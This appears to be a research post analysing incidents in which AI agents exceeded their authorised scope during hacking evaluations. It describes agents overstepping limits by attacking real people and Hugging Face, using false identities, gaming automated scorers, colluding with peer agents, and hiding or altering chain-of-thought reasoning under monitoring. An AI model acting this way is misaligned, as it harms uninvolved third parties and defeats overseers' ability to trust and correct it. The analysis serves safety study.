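AISI later tested the models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, while Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error had given both Astra models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted about 15 hours, and AISI saw both models form hypotheses, test them and adapt to unfamiliar problems. The results are good evidence that the models differ in ability, but not that they ignore limits, because AISI had asked them to break into the network.

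### How much the rules still mattered

Astra's behaviour in the September simulation doesn't fit the exclusivity claim neatly. AISI repeated the test, this time telling Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. Astra still completed some attacks, but Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the behaviour fell substantially. Clearer rules would make little difference to a system that cared only about the result, unless it took them as a sign that an attack would earn no credit.

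Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In other runs it recognized that an action was out of scope, then went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

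A contractor who badly wants to finish a job may behave like this. He asks the owner whether he can take down a wall, gets a vague answer and takes it down. He cares about permission but accepts very weak evidence that he has it. On this reading, Astra gave its rules some weight, but not enough to stop when the wording was ambiguous.

### The same two models in the opposite order

OpenAI's own tests produced the opposite ranking of Sol and Astra. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for one comparison.

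| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorized target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious warnings as Sol did.

Both sets of results could be correct. A model may have learned to respect boundaries in the situations its developer thought of and still cross them in others. AISI chose an unusually difficult case, in which earlier attempts had failed and the classifiers were off, while OpenAI's coding tasks are probably closer to ordinary use. OpenAI has a commercial interest in a good result, but it published the unfavourable AISI findings in Astra's system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks.

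The reduction in warnings could also mean that Astra revealed less of its misconduct. Testers often look for misconduct by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. When OpenAI asked models to alter this reasoning in specified ways, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time on reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. Astra also sometimes wrote much less when it knew that someone was monitoring it. In its earlier post on Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol's open misconduct, and said that it might worry more about a later model that showed much less. This explanation fits the fall from 48 percent to zero less well, because going beyond an authorized target is easier to detect from actions alone.

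The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI cancelled its October release because, according to head of safety systems Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, or for telling users accurately what it had done. Comparing only released models would leave Astra out and give too favourable a picture of how behaviour changes as models improve.

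Anthropic's models show a similar mixture. In tests before release, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to selected partners, behaved about as well as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and better than all the company's other earlier models. Such tests can miss a lot. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only later, when Anthropic's staff were using it internally under monitoring.

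### Mythos 5 and the real targets

In July 2026, some agents in one of AISI's hacking tests acted against real people and organizations. They tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests models with internet access and some safety filters off. OpenAI says the instructions identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope.

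AISI ran this exercise 122 times, according to 田渕's *Mythos 5、サプライチェーン攻撃を仕掛ける 19件の無許可行動はなぜ起きたか?* (2026). Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 percent). The other models took none in the remaining 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents left messages and accounts that later agents reused. The researchers told Axios that the 19 unsanctioned actions they recorded came from "a few connected behaviors" (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

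Two faults in the exercise probably made the behaviour more likely. A mistake in the instructions for some runs left no legitimate solution, and the instructions did not expressly prohibit deceiving people. These faults can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also took unsanctioned action in some runs that had a legitimate solution.

AISI and Anthropic published follow-up studies on 23 October. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done and let it continue. AISI then repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked just as often. When asked, it would agree that an attack would do harm, and then carry it out. It also often mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never mistook a simulated target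 for a real one. AISI calls this motivated reasoning and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in Anthropic's less capable models.

This resembles an outcome-revaluation test, except that AISI changed what the model knew about a side effect rather than the value of the goal. The model may have continued the attacks because it cared about finishing the exercise and gave little weight to the person, or because it was following a learned pattern that no longer depended on consequences, like the rat that keeps pressing the lever. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that the exercise was over and nobody wanted the result any more, then seeing whether it stopped attacking. The model's motivated reasoning is a slight sign that harm still mattered to it, because a model that didn't care about harm would have no need to persuade itself that its target was simulated.

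Anthropic restarted several models from one point in Mythos 5's record and compared what they did next. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13 percent. This comparison is better than most because everything before that point was the same for all the models. But Mythos 5 was continuing its own work, while the others had to take over another model's. The replays also don't measure how often another model would have reached that point by itself.

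### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

In a larger incident in July, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most were copies of an unreleased research model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning to study their motives. In each task, an agent had to obtain a hidden piece of data by using one specified weakness in a program, and the instructions ruled out other methods. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete using the specified weakness.

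Cotra (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. They knew that this was out of scope and unethical. Cotra says she had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

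The agents therefore seem to have aimed for a passing score more than a solved task. This is close to what Christiano expected of systems trained on reward. Their behavior also fits a simpler explanation from one of Cotra's readers, that they were trying very hard to complete their tasks and that communicating with one another or influencing the scorer became useful for doing so.

Neither account fits all of their behaviour. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, with nothing to gain, and many seemed generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher remarked that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this. If so, a habit of cooperating made the attack larger, and habits can help a bad plan succeed as well as restrain one.

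The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of Sol to analyse it. They warn that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying and may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. They did not examine how training produced the behaviour.

### Five explanations

Greater capability probably contributed to these events, since only a model that can break into systems can break into the wrong one. It can also contribute indirectly, because a stronger agent may exhaust the permitted methods sooner, recognize that they won't work, and have time left to look for others.

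Reinforcement learning on long tasks could produce the same behaviour without any change in what a model is able to do. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard training task passes 5 percent of the time, and a cheating attempt passes 40 percent of the time because the scorer misses some cheats. Reward will then strengthen cheating eight times as often per attempt. On an easy task, where honest attempts pass 90 percent of the time, reward will strengthen honesty more often. Training on harder tasks could therefore teach more cheating even if the model never predicts the reward, and such cheating would be pseudoconsequentialist. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. The investigators would need access to records that only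 the developers have.

Disabled safeguards help explain why the attacks got as far as they did. They don't easily explain why Astra completed more attacks than Sol, because AISI switched off the classifiers for both. Similarly, a faulty set-up can help explain what the models did, but it doesn't easily explain differences between them if they all faced the same fault, although a stronger model may exploit it more.

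Selective reporting affects the count of incidents more than it affects side-by-side tests. After July, companies and testers searched old records for similar cases, so a cluster of disclosures in August and September doesn't show that agents had just become worse. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records that an initial scan had flagged. The review confirmed four incidents the company already knew about and found no others of similar severity. All four came from tests by the same outside partner, which had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access when Claude was actually online. This suggests serious cases were rare and depended heavily on the set-up. The side-by-side tests involve some selection too, because AISI used information from earlier incidents to design its September simulation, which looked for a failure AISI already knew about.

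### Why comparing releases cannot separate them

Suppose that the rate of out-of-scope attacks depends on a model's capability, *C*, and on how much reinforcement it has had on long tasks, *R*:

$$\text{rate}=k+bC+cR$$

Here *k* covers everything that is the same for all models, such as the missing classifiers, and *b* and *c* are the effects of capability and reinforcement. If both *C* and *R* rise by one unit between Sol and Astra, the increase from 6.3 to 29.2 percent tells us only that

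$$b+c=22.9$$

Capability could account for all, some or none of the increase. Adding GPT-5.5 to the comparison doesn't separate the effects of capability and reinforcement if both rose together between those models as well. New releases also differ in their training text, their instructions and how their developers reward good conduct, and any of these differences could affect behavior. In OpenAI's results, the more capable model broke limits less often, which shows that these other factors can outweigh any effect of capability, at least on some tests.

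Developers could separate the effects of capability and reward by training two copies of one model on the same long tasks, one with a scorer that catches nearly all cheating and the other with a scorer that misses much of it. If the copies ended up equally capable but only the second broke rules, the cause would be the reward. If both broke rules more often as they improved, capability would be a more likely cause.

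The test would also need rules that a weak model can break as easily as a strong one, which excludes most hacking exercises. A simulated business would work better, such as Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a vending-machine company. Researchers could instruct the model to make as much money as possible but to pay every refund it owes. Withholding a three-dollar refund takes no special skill, so if more capable models did it more often, greater skill at breaking rules could not explain the difference.
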